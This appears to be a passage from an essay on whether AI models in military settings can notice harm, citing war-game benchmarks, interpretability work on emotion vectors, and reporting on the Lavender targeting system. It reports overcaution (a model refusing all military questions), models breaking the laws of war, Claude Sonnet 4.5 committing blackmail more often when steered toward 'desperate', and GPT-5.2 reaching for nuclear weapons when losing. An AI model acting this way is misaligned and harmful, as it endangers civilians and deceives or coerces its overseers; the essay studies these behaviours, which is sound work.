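Real criminal orders are seldom obviously criminal. The drone operator's commander has told her that the strike is lawful, and the evidence that it is wrong is a small figure on a screen. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that, for this reason, testing whether models refuse explicit violations may not be enough, and that researchers should also look at the choices models make over the course of a conflict. Models can also refuse too much. A model that declined every military question would score 100% on a test like Mavi's, but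 would be useless to an officer who wanted to know whether she had to call off an attack.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested AI models in 136 military scenarios. How readily a model refused to take part did not predict how well it obeyed the law when it took part. Every model broke the law in some scenarios.

| Kind of violation | Share of all violations |
|---|---|
| Disproportionate force | 38% |
| Attacks on protected sites | 27% |
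| Indiscriminate attacks on civilians | 19% |
| Restricted weapons | 11% |
| Other | 5% |

The large commercial models tended to make subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several aims. Small models designed to run on equipment in the field made more basic mistakes, and a drone that loses contact with its base may have to rely on one. *WARBENCH* attributes most violations to a failure to detect the circumstances that made an attack unlawful. Horror might make a person look again at that point.

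### Emotion patterns inside a model

A model's answers alone don't show whether any internal state guided them. Sofroniew and colleagues adjusted emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed how often it committed blackmail. They also observed the vectors without adjusting them. The vectors responded as a user described an increasingly dangerous situation. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" vector became active before the model began its sympathetic reply. In these cases the model was registering something about the person it was answering, not telling a story about an emotional character, and this is at least a small part of noticing harm.

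Sofroniew and colleagues attribute these patterns to how developers train models. A model that predicts human writing has to keep track of what people feel, because an angry person writes differently from a calm one. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, and it can use the same patterns in that role. This explanation works whether or not the model feels anything, which is a good reason not to infer feeling from the patterns. Asking the model would not help, because it has learned from millions of descriptions of feelings and could produce another without feeling anything. Researchers have no accepted test for feeling in a machine.

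A researcher could test whether an unfelt state can restrain killing as horror does. She could strengthen a model's pattern for horror in a game like Touchent's and see whether it launched less often. She would also have to check that the model still noticed who was in danger and had not begun to refuse everything.

The same method might explain the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to commit blackmail when researchers strengthened its internal representation of "desperate". A state like desperation may have influenced both models, but this is only a guess, because they are different models and Payne did not examine the internal workings of his. If the guess is right, a machine without feelings could still have something like the panic that Arkin hoped to remove from war.

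### Officers who approve a machine's targets

Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that armed forces already use AI to advise human strategists. A person who can feel horror still makes the decision in that arrangement, but whether she sees anything that could horrify her depends on what the system shows her.

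In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Lavender is not a language model, and it did not launch attacks itself.

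The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would be 3,700 people if that rate held for the whole list. Some of them spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and that it often bombed these men at home with their families.

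The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. This contradicts what the officers, speaking anonymously, said about how carefully people checked.

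If the officers' account is accurate, someone in their position saw very little that could have horrified them. They had only a name and a few seconds to consider it, while the drone operator has a picture of a boy. They also learned little afterwards because, they said, the army saved time by no longer routinely checking how many people a bomb had killed when the target was a junior militant. Under these conditions, Arkin's robot could not have accumulated guilt from its own observations, because its formula needs a count of the dead.

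One officer told Abraham that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and said of the system, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." By this officer's account, the machine's coldness made killing easier for people who were grieving, which is closer to what Renic and Schwarz feared than to what Arkin hoped. People also quickly grow numb to large numbers, so with tens of thousands of names on the list, one more was unlikely to move anyone much.

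An army could change some of this by showing the officer who else lives in the house, giving her several minutes instead of 20 seconds, and telling her the next day how many people had died. She would at least know whom she was being asked to kill, but she might still approve the strike. Many of Milgram's participants went on giving shocks to a man in the same room.
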